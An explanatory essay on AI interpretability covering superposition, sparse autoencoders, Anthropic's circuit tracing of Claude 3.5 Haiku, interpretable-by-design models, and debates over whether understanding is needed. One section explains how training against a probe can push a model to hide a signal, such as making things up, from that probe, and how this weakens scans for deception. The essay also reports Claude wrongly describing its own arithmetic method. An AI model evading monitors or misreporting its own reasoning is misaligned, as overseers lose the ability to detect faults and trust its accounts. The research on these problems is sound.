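In the addition network, most neurons dealt with one frequency each, so the researchers could study them one at a time. Most neurons in language models are much harder to interpret. Anthropic's researchers found a few that represented a single word or concept, but Amodei describes the vast majority as an "incoherent pastiche" of unrelated words and concepts. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things *polysemantic*.

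*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Each feature corresponds to a particular pattern of activation across many neurons, or a direction in the space of activations. With two neurons, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, but more features fit if they are allowed to interfere with one another a little.

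Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in two numbers. The best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store a set of features, the network adds up their directions. To check whether a feature is present, it measures how far the stored pair of numbers points in that feature's direction, by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A measured against itself gives 1. Any two different features give −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, so whenever A is present, B and C each appear to be present by −0.5. The network can remove this interference with the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

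| Features present | Stored numbers | Readings for A, B, C | After replacing negatives with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network perfectly recovers a feature that occurs alone. When two occur together, it recovers each at half strength, and when three do, it recovers none. So the arrangement is useful only if features rarely occur together. If each occurs independently 1% of the time, then when any feature is present, it is the only one about 99% of the time. Many features of text seem to be rare, since few passages mention any particular person or subject.

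Elhage and colleagues saw small networks learn such arrangements in training. They gave a network five features and two numbers to store them in. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without the zeroing step never stored more features than could fit at right angles to each other.

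The number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so a large model could store many more features than it has neurons. A person who looked at one neuron would then see a mix of features. Even in the triangle, the first stored number rises with A and falls with both B and C, so it has no single meaning.

Elhage and colleagues built their small networks with made-up features, and they say it is "very unclear" how far the results apply to real models. Sharkey and colleagues add that the hypothesis may be a useful way to think without being true, and by late 2026 researchers were openly disputing it. Meanwhile, they used it to plan their work, looking for directions instead of neurons and expecting to find more directions than neurons.

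### How sparse autoencoders look for features

A *sparse autoencoder* can return more directions than there are neurons, unlike older statistical methods for finding patterns in activations. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. It learns to rewrite each list of activations as a few active features from a long list, and then to rebuild the original activations from those features.

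If x is a list of activations from one layer of the model, the usual form is:

Encoder: f = max(0, Ex + b)

Decoder: x̂ = Df + c

Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f1 + f2 + … + fn)

The encoder turns the activations x into f, a list of how active each feature is. It multiplies x by a table of weights E, adds constants b, and replaces negative results with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's activity by that feature's direction, which is a column of D, then adds up the results and constants c to get x̂, its reconstruction of x. Gradient descent adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce the loss, which is the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total activity of the features. Researchers choose λ to set how much the penalty counts.

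The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the activations are (1, 0). The decoder can rebuild them from A alone, with f = (1, 0, 0), or from twice A plus B plus C, with f = (2, 1, 1), because B and C together cancel one of the two As. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the description with a single feature. The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly wrong. If λ is 0.2, for example, the loss is lowest when the coefficient of A is 0.9 instead of 1. A larger λ gives shorter but less accurate descriptions.

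The autoencoder finds features without naming them, so people or another AI model label each one by reading the passages in which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. According to Amodei, the company has found a feature for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

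Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million may be a small fraction. The reconstructions also leave out much of what a model relies on. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, so that the model had to work from the reconstructed activations. Its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Even a perfect list of features wouldn't show how the model gets from one feature to the next.

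### Tracing how a chatbot adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing those steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how the method works, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

The researchers first trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. Whereas an autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, a transcoder uses the input to a layer of neurons to predict the layer's output, so its features can stand in for the neurons. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical *token*, a word or piece of a word.

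Replacing the neurons with these features gave the researchers a "replacement model" that was easier to read but only roughly matched the original. In tests on a smaller research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, excluding the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore added correction terms that made up the difference. They also copied the original model's attention patterns for that prompt, which determine where the model moves information from. The replacement then gave exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though not necessarily by the same steps.

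The researchers could now draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing the answer. They calculated the strength of each connection by multiplying the activity of the earlier feature by the weight that linked it to the later one. For example, a feature with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to another feature adds 1.5 to that feature's input. A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so they deleted the weak ones and manually grouped features with similar roles.

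For the prompt "36+59=", the graph showed several calculations running side by side. One estimated the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another worked out only the last digit. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" led to one for "the sum ends in 5", as if Claude had memorised the addition table for single digits. Together, a sum near 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95. Claude did not carry a 1 the way children learn to at school, although it said it had when the researchers asked.

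The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6, the calculation of the last digit broke down, but the estimate of size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 9, the answer should have been 92 by the same reasoning, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and advise readers not to rely much on the exact digits. The experiments confirm that the two calculations are separate, but they don't show that anyone could predict every answer from the graph.

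The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. One example was a list of academic references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model had to supply the year of that volume, 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that represents 9 plus 9, the model gave 1998. The feature did the same job in a very different text, as one would hope if the explanation covers the trained model and not just a single output.

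The method also works on some factual questions. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". But the graph contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was also using a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

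Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They decided for themselves what counted as satisfying, and they say that even in the successful cases they uncovered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. All the examples they published come from those successful cases.

The researchers could explain many of the failures. Because they copied the attention patterns from the original model, they couldn't say why attention had gone where it did. When they gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model picked (B) because a feature marked (B) as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. In another case, a user had disguised a request for malicious software with odd capital letters. The graph for the disguised words consisted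 almost entirely of correction terms, which nobody can interpret, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

The researchers also sometimes mislabeled features. Addition is unusual because researchers can check a feature against every pair of two-digit numbers. When they did, they found numerous mistakes they had made by relying on example texts alone. For instance, they had labeled the feature for "6 plus 9" as "the sum ends in 5", which would also cover 7 + 8. They expect to do worse with vaguer subjects, such as the many ways of refusing a request. Those subjects are closer to what Amodei's scan would have to detect, and nobody can list all the right answers for them.

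### Progress since the first graphs

Lindsey and colleagues called their method a "stepping stone" and expected to replace it, but so far researchers have mostly repaired it. On 31 July 2025, Anthropic published a way to explain attention patterns through the interactions of features, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the company's interpretability papers. This addresses the kind of failure seen in the question about the war. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can explore the features of openly available models, announced circuit tracing with attention in spring 2026.

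Tassis and Crovella (2026) do not use a replacement model. Their method, ACC++, looks for the signals that cause a model to attend from one token to another and extracts a circuit from a single run of the original model, without patching. This avoids one of the main doubts about the 2025 graphs, which is whether the replacement model works the same way as the original.

This doubt remains for transcoders. Outside researchers at the company Goodfire repeated the method on a mechanism that was already understood. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports that the method found interesting structure with little guidance, but that it may represent mechanisms differently from how the model carries them out. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar. When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, they saw features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen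 one another over several layers. The cross-layer version merged these steps and hid the exchange. A February 2026 post listed on GreaterWrong's *transformer circuits* page goes further and argues that the way researchers train cross-layer transcoders encourages them to learn unfaithful circuits. A graph that skips steps could still help predict an answer, but it could mislead an auditor who wanted to know how the model reached that answer.

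Researchers also have far more support than they did a few years ago. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published in September 2026, reports that every leading AI company now has a team trying to work out what its models are doing, and that Google DeepMind had released the largest open set of interpretability tools so far. But the companies still admitted that they did not fully understand their models. The week the article appeared, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and that Anthropic would need new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones, to keep up.

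Anthropic's 2027 deadline has not yet passed. To meet its goal, the company needs a method that reliably finds most problems, including ones nobody suspected. Its 2025 method gave a satisfying account of a small model's behavior on about one prompt in four. In good cases, this took a trained researcher an hour or two, plus more time for follow-up tests. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that finding no dangerous reasoning with these tools would be only modest evidence that a model was safe, because they might well have missed it. The work on attention fills one of the gaps they identified. The larger gaps remained open in 2026. No feature accounts for some of the model's activity, and the copies that researchers study may not work like the original.

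## The view that systems must be built to be understood

Some researchers think a model's form should be restricted before training, so that people can understand how the trained model works. They call such a model *interpretable by design*. They consider it a mistake to train a network without these restrictions and only then try to work out what it does.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) makes this case for decisions about bail, credit and medical treatment. Organisations often train an opaque model and then a second, simpler model that imitates the first to explain it. She argues that the imitation can't match the original everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. Some of the explanations must therefore be wrong, and a person who receives one can't tell whether it is. She wants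 organisations to make the decision with a readable model instead, so that the calculation itself is the explanation.

Different restrictions help in different fields. For tables of facts such as age, income and past arrests, Rudin usually wants the model to be short, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

### A model four lines long

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give an example. They used the records from Broward County, Florida, that ProPublica had used to investigate COMPAS. Their program, CORELS, produced this list for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

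1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

To use it, one starts at the top and stops at the first line that applies:

| Person | Line that applies | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
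| Man of 19, no prior offences | 1 | Arrest |
| Woman of 19, no prior offences | 4 | No arrest |
| Man of 22, two prior offences | 2 | Arrest |
| Man of 30, three prior offences | 4 | No arrest |
| Woman of 45, five prior offences | 3 | Arrest |

Anyone who has read the four lines can apply them to people who aren't in the table and can see what to object to. A man of 19 with a clean record gets a worse prediction than a woman of 19 with the same record, and his prediction changes on his 21st birthday. A judge can see that the seriousness of the current charge doesn't affect the prediction. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores it too, but many judges may not know this.

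On people whose records the program had not seen, the list was right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, but COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

This comparison is limited evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks that people could read it if its owner published it. The result suggests that courts gain no accuracy from the secrecy, but not that short rules can match a complex learned model. Angelino and colleagues gave better evidence for that when they found that their lists were also as accurate as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

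CORELS searches for the rule list with the lowest score. A list's score is the share of people it gets wrong plus a fixed penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, a rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, but the program can discard most of them early. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.36, and the three rules in an unfinished list already get 34% of people wrong. Adding rules can't undo those errors, because the first rule that applies to a person decides the prediction. The unfinished list can therefore never score below 0.37, so the program can drop it and every longer list that begins the same way. On the Florida data, the search took less than a minute. When it finishes, the program has proved that no list made from the same conditions scores lower, so its creators know how well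 this kind of model can do on the training data.

Angelino and colleagues warn that the list only predicts. It doesn't say what causes people to reoffend, so nobody should base policy on it.

### Where readable models are as accurate

Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data, such as tables whose columns already mean something to people. In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO held a contest to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team, which included Rudin, instead submitted an *additive model*, which predicted as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

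An additive model gives each input its own score and adds up the scores. The score for income, for example, can rise and fall in any pattern, but a person can draw it as a single curve and see what any income contributes. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) write in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* that additive models with few terms are now the most common kind in financial risk scoring.

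The restriction rules out some tasks. In an additive model, switching on input x changes the total by the same amount whatever y is. The "exclusive or" task requires the total to rise by 1 if y is off and fall by 1 if y is on, so no additive model can do it. Designers can solve this by adding a term for the pair, as in x + y − 2xy, which is right in all four cases and still easy to read. But 100 inputs have 4,950 pairs, and a model that used them all would no longer be readable.

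Sometimes a readable model is more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team could read its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

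Rudin also has a general reason to expect good simple models to exist. When data is limited, many models usually do almost equally well, and she calls this group the *Rashomon set*. She suspects that the larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a model that people can read. Her argument also seems to depend on having meaningful inputs. A short rule about pixels would probably be useless, because a single pixel, unlike an input such as "prior offences", means nothing by itself.

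Interpretable models take more work to build, because finding the best one can be computationally very hard and someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as interpretable. It is also harder to make money from a model that fits on an index card. Rudin therefore suggests that governments could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require companies that introduce a black box to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. In 2018 she had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, though she had worked mostly on problems in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data comes in tables.

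### Networks with readable last steps

For images, Rudin's colleagues restrict only the end of the network. During training, their network picks out parts of training pictures to serve as prototypes, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. It then measures how closely parts of a new picture resemble the prototypes and classifies the bird by a weighted sum of these similarities. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from, although they are harder to train. A person can see which patch the network matched to which prototype, but the earlier layers, which nobody can read, still determine what counts as similar.

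A *concept bottleneck* works in much the same way with named concepts. The network first estimates how strongly each concept applies, then computes its answer from those estimates alone, usually as a weighted sum. Suppose a model that sorts restaurant reviews gives "praises the food" 0.9 and "complains about slow service" 0.8, with weights of 2 and −1. The total is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so the model classifies the review as positive. People can see how much each concept contributed to the answer, and they can correct an estimate to see how the answer changes.

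Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built language models this way. Their models were competitive with ordinary models at classifying texts, and sometimes better. The main drawback is that a person or another AI model has to label which concepts apply to the training examples. The estimates can also come to carry information that their names don't mention, a fault known as *concept leakage*. For example, the network might learn to output 0.81 instead of 0.80 for "complains about slow service" whenever a review mentions a certain city, so the estimate would also reflect whether the city was mentioned.

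### Setting most of the weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried restricting the whole network in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

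The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has only 12 parts and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Much later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The model then writes a double mark if the value is positive and a single one if it is negative.

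In another task, the model had to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. Gao and colleagues found that it marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. A flat list of 10 tokens has one opening bracket and an average of 0.1, so the model writes one closing bracket, while a nested list of the same length has two opening brackets and an average of 0.2, so it writes two. But a nested list of 20 tokens also has an average of 0.1, so by this rule the model would wrongly close it with one bracket.

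The researchers predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the full model made it on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. They could also make the model add an extra bracket by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list. This meets Sharkey and colleagues' standard for real understanding, which is that people can use a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour.

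Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, in training and in use, than dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. The few parts that track brackets had 283 connections to the rest of the network, so that circuit would probably be hard to find without already knowing which task to look for.

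In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reported that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, which is not true of dense models. Gao and colleagues hope that researchers can learn from sparse models what to look for in larger ones. They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text, and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. The same procedure had a weaker effect on a second task.

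### A language model built around 33,000 concepts

The largest language model of this kind appears to be Steerling-8B, which has eight billion weights and was released by the start-up Guide Labs in February 2026. Guide Labs says in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that it can trace any token the model produces to the prompt, to concepts that people understand, and to the training data. The commercial product that Guide Labs launched in June still ran on this model.

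The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes a concept bottleneck just before the output. Guide Labs used AI models to compile more than 33,000 named concepts and to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. Since no list covers everything, the model also learns about three times as many unnamed concepts, and a remainder holds whatever neither group captures. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum:

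score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

If the named concepts add 3 to the score of the word "risk", the unnamed ones add 1 and the remainder adds 0.5, then the score is 4.5, and these three parts account for all of it at this step. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets" were among the concepts that contributed most.

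About 88% of the model's output scores come from concepts, but this figure includes unnamed concepts, which may mean nothing to a reader. The names also vary in quality. When Guide Labs showed people the words most typical of 100 sampled concepts, they rated the words as a recognisable concept in 55% of answers and as incoherent or noisy in 17%. The link to training data is also weaker than the release post suggests. The system finds training passages that resemble the output, but the technical report says that this is not a "faithful or causal account" of where the output came from. The bottleneck also leaves the layers below it unchanged, so it can show that "Risk and Danger" raised a word's score, but not how the model decided that the concept applied.

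### Whether larger models pay a price

Guide Labs says that interpretability adds only a small, fixed overhead. The concept module takes up 4% of Steerling-8B's weights, and the share would be smaller in a larger model. On average, the model scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times more computing power. The company also trained smaller models with and without the module and found that the penalty did not grow with size.

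This is the best evidence so far that readable language models need not be much weaker, but it is limited. The paired models used hundreds of times less computing power than Steerling-8B, which is itself small. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, Steerling-8B got 30% after its main training run, barely better than guessing. Guide Labs blames the training schedule, and in a trial of further training the score rose to 42%. The leading commercial models do far better. Guide Labs also tried removing the remainder so that every prediction would go through the concepts, but the model lost so much ability that the company put the remainder back. So the loss in performance is small partly because the model may leave some of its work unexplained.

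The statistician Bryon Aragam is more confident. He says in Robinson (2026), *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*, that one can build "the biggest, deepest neural network and still have interpretability baked in". But one of his methods avoids months or years of retraining by adding a small module with a few adjustable controls to a finished model. That may give people useful control over the model without making the rest of it readable.

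Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, accept that there is a trade-off between interpretability and the range of patterns a model can express. They treat interpretability as a choice that depends on the job. Physicists who train a network to imitate a slow simulation, for example, can do without most of it, because they can check the network against the simulation. Courts deciding on bail have no similar way to check a risk score, and the Florida comparison suggests that they may not have to give up any accuracy to get a readable one. Nobody has yet shown that a readable general-purpose chatbot can match the best opaque ones.

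### Using interpretability tools during training

Guide Labs trains its model to make its internal concepts match the labels. In a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, a reader objected that this could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The concepts do have an effect, because they are part of the sum that produces each output, but a concept can affect the output without doing what its name suggests. When Guide Labs tested the model after its main training run, it tried to bring up chosen concepts by adding their directions to the activations. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the directions were added, and the text got worse. Asking for the concept in the prompt gave better results overall. The company then added training meant to make the model respond to the added directions.

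Goodfire wants to use interpretability tools much more widely in training. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data or the objective, and try again. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes *intentional design*, in which developers look at what each example would teach the model and choose which parts to keep. For instance, ordinary training on a sum worked out in pirate speech will make the model better at arithmetic but also more likely to talk like a pirate. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to split the planned change to the model into features, some for arithmetic and some for pirate speech. A developer could then keep the arithmetic features and reject the pirate speech features.

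Deleting the pirate directions from the update isn't enough, because training produces another way to represent pirate speech. A similar problem arises with a *probe*, a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict, for example, whether the model is making something up. Suppose the probe uses one activation, and developers penalise the model whenever that activation is high. Gradient descent can reduce the penalty by making the model make things up less often, or by moving the signal to an activation that the probe doesn't use. In the second case, the model still makes things up, but the developers can no longer use the probe to detect it.

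Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the method fail in this way but says modest changes have prevented the failure so far. To reduce made-up statements, it ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the results as a reward. The model in training could affect its reward only through what it wrote, not by rearranging its activations. Goodfire reports that the approach kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect made-up statements in the trained model. These results are encouraging, but Goodfire says its current techniques mostly shape fairly simple behaviours. A model might still learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy doesn't recognise.

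Using interpretability tools in training also conflicts with Amodei's plan to scan finished models for deception. A clean scan is weaker evidence that a model is not deceptive if the developers have trained the model to pass it. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. That would help if the two sets fail in different ways, but tools that look for the same kind of feature may well miss the same things.

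### Readable to its makers, hidden from everyone else

Even a fully readable model helps only people who are allowed to read it. Zhong and colleagues show how a company can use such a model and give a true reason for each refusal while revealing as little of the model as possible. They want to protect companies from rivals who submit many made-up applications and use the answers to build a copy. An explanation makes copying easier because it reveals how the model treats a whole group of people.

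Zhong and colleagues' method adds true but unnecessary details to explanations. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. A 20-year-old applicant asks why, and the lender answers, "Your income is below $5,000 and you are 20 or younger." The researchers count this answer as faithful because it contains the whole rule the model used. If 1,000 past applicants had incomes below $5,000 and only 40 of them were 20 or younger, the answer reveals how the model treats 40 people instead of 1,000. The program picks the extra details that make this group as small as possible, within a limit on the length of the explanation.

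The lender fully meets the knowledge principle here but withholds much of what the explanation principle calls for. The applicant could reasonably conclude that age mattered, wait until they turn 21, apply again with the same income and be refused again. Zhong and colleagues reply that an explanation need not be complete, and that companies that can't protect a readable model may keep using black boxes with unfaithful explanations. Rudin, one of the three, had earlier suggested another way to pay for readable models, by giving their creators a lump sum and releasing the models to the public.

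## The view that full understanding is out of reach or not required

Researchers who study the inner workings of trained networks and engineers who build readable ones both want creators to understand their systems. Others doubt that this aim is sensible. Some say that the creators of a large model cannot fully understand it, and some say that they do not need to. Neither claim implies the other, though people often confuse them. Physicists could probably learn more about a network that imitates one of their simulations, but they may have no reason to if they can check its outputs. If nobody can understand a model that many people depend on, that may be a reason to worry.

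### Fitting a trillion weights into a paragraph

The main argument that creators cannot understand large models is that the models are far larger than any explanation a person can keep in mind. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.

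Reading the weights of a trillion-weight model at one per second, without stopping, would take about 31,700 years. At two bytes per weight, the file is two billion times as long as a one-kilobyte explanation. AI Frontiers argues that if such a short text could adequately explain the model, engineers could probably have built something much smaller in the first place. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a similar point in 2018. He said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem ages ago.

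A summary of how a model works can cover the main patterns but will leave out the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and risks often arise in those cases. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, did one task. They found a group of neurons that seemed to be involved, but when they changed the format of the task slightly, those neurons explained less of what the model did.

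The argument is weaker than the numbers make it seem, because one short rule can describe many cases. The network that learned modular addition had 12,769 sums to get right, and one trigonometric rule with five frequencies covers them all. A short explanation doesn't always make the thing it explains unnecessary, though one could object that it does here, since nobody needs a neural network to add. People still need a telephone directory, even though "find the name and read the number beside it" explains how it works. Creators might likewise be able to explain in a sentence how a model looks up the capital of a state, without listing the capitals. However, nobody has yet shown that large models in general reason by processes people can grasp, which AI Frontiers calls an assumption.

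Engineers understand bridges without knowing the position of every atom. Knowing the strength of the steel and the weight the bridge must carry is enough, because the differences between individual atoms mostly average out. It is less clear that the details of a network average out. AI Frontiers reports that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that many details don't matter. But in the small "exclusive or" network, changing one multiplier from −2 to −1 makes only one of its four answers wrong. If large models can have faults as local as this, a description of their average behaviour will miss them.

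Philosophers have a more exact version of the claim. Humphreys calls a process *essentially epistemically opaque* to people if human nature makes it impossible for them to know everything relevant about it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, take this to mean that people can't, in the time they have, access and check all the steps that would justify the result. By this definition, most large computations are opaque. But Durán and Formanek also allow people to group steps together. Someone who already knows how an adding circuit works can treat it as a single step without rechecking its parts. How much people can understand therefore depends on both the number of weights and how many such groups they can find.

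The limit of one paragraph also applies to one person at one moment, whereas the knowledge principle concerns the creators as a group, who could divide a very long account among hundreds of specialists and look up the part they need. The compression argument makes it very unlikely that anyone will ever have a short account that predicts everything a large model does, but it doesn't rule out creators finding out how the model produces the behaviour they care about most.

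### Solutions that physicists cannot follow

Some scientists worry that people won't understand what a network has discovered, even if they can see how it works. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects that computers will soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that he calls this the "dystopia of future science". He finds it unacceptable because he thinks the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

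AI can already do much of the calculating. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test of unpublished research problems, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. By the time the physicists had compiled the full set, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90% of the problems. People had already solved these problems, so they could follow the answers. Krenn is concerned about problems that have no human solution to compare against.

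Krenn still thinks that tools, possibly AI ones, could break such solutions into manageable chunks, much as an engineer treats an adding circuit as one step. Other researchers have tried to teach people concepts that a machine has learned, with some success in chess. Krenn's warning doesn't show that such tools will fail, and it is a reason to build them.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

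People who think creators don't need to understand their models often compare the models to medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century and are still not sure why it works.

A trial can show that a drug works without showing how. Researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment, so the groups should differ only in what they receive. If one group does clearly better, the treatment is the likely cause.

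Patients can also suffer when doctors trust an explanation more than they trust results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because these people had higher rates of cancer and death than the comparison group.

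Some people who might use medical AI would trust it without understanding how it works. In *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a set of interviews about diagnosing rare diseases, one participant would need only a good randomised trial to trust an AI system, as with a new heart drug. But many of the others wanted to know how the algorithms worked and rejected "blind faith" in their output.

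Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and models need similar limits. A neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating was right for those patients, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. Defenders of the medical comparison conclude that people should use a model only for the exact decision it was tested on. This is practical for a pneumonia score, but much less so for a chatbot that people consult about almost anything.

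### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Formanek generalize this way of thinking as *computational reliabilism*. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a reliable machine that makes a good espresso today will probably make a good one tomorrow, whereas a good espresso from an unreliable machine is just luck. The drinker doesn't have to know how the machine works.

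Durán and Formanek give four grounds for calling a computer simulation reliable. Its makers can check that the program carries out its mathematics correctly and that its results match measurements. They can also see whether differently built models give the same result, consider how well similar methods have worked before, and draw on expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak evidence by itself. Each of these methods must be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

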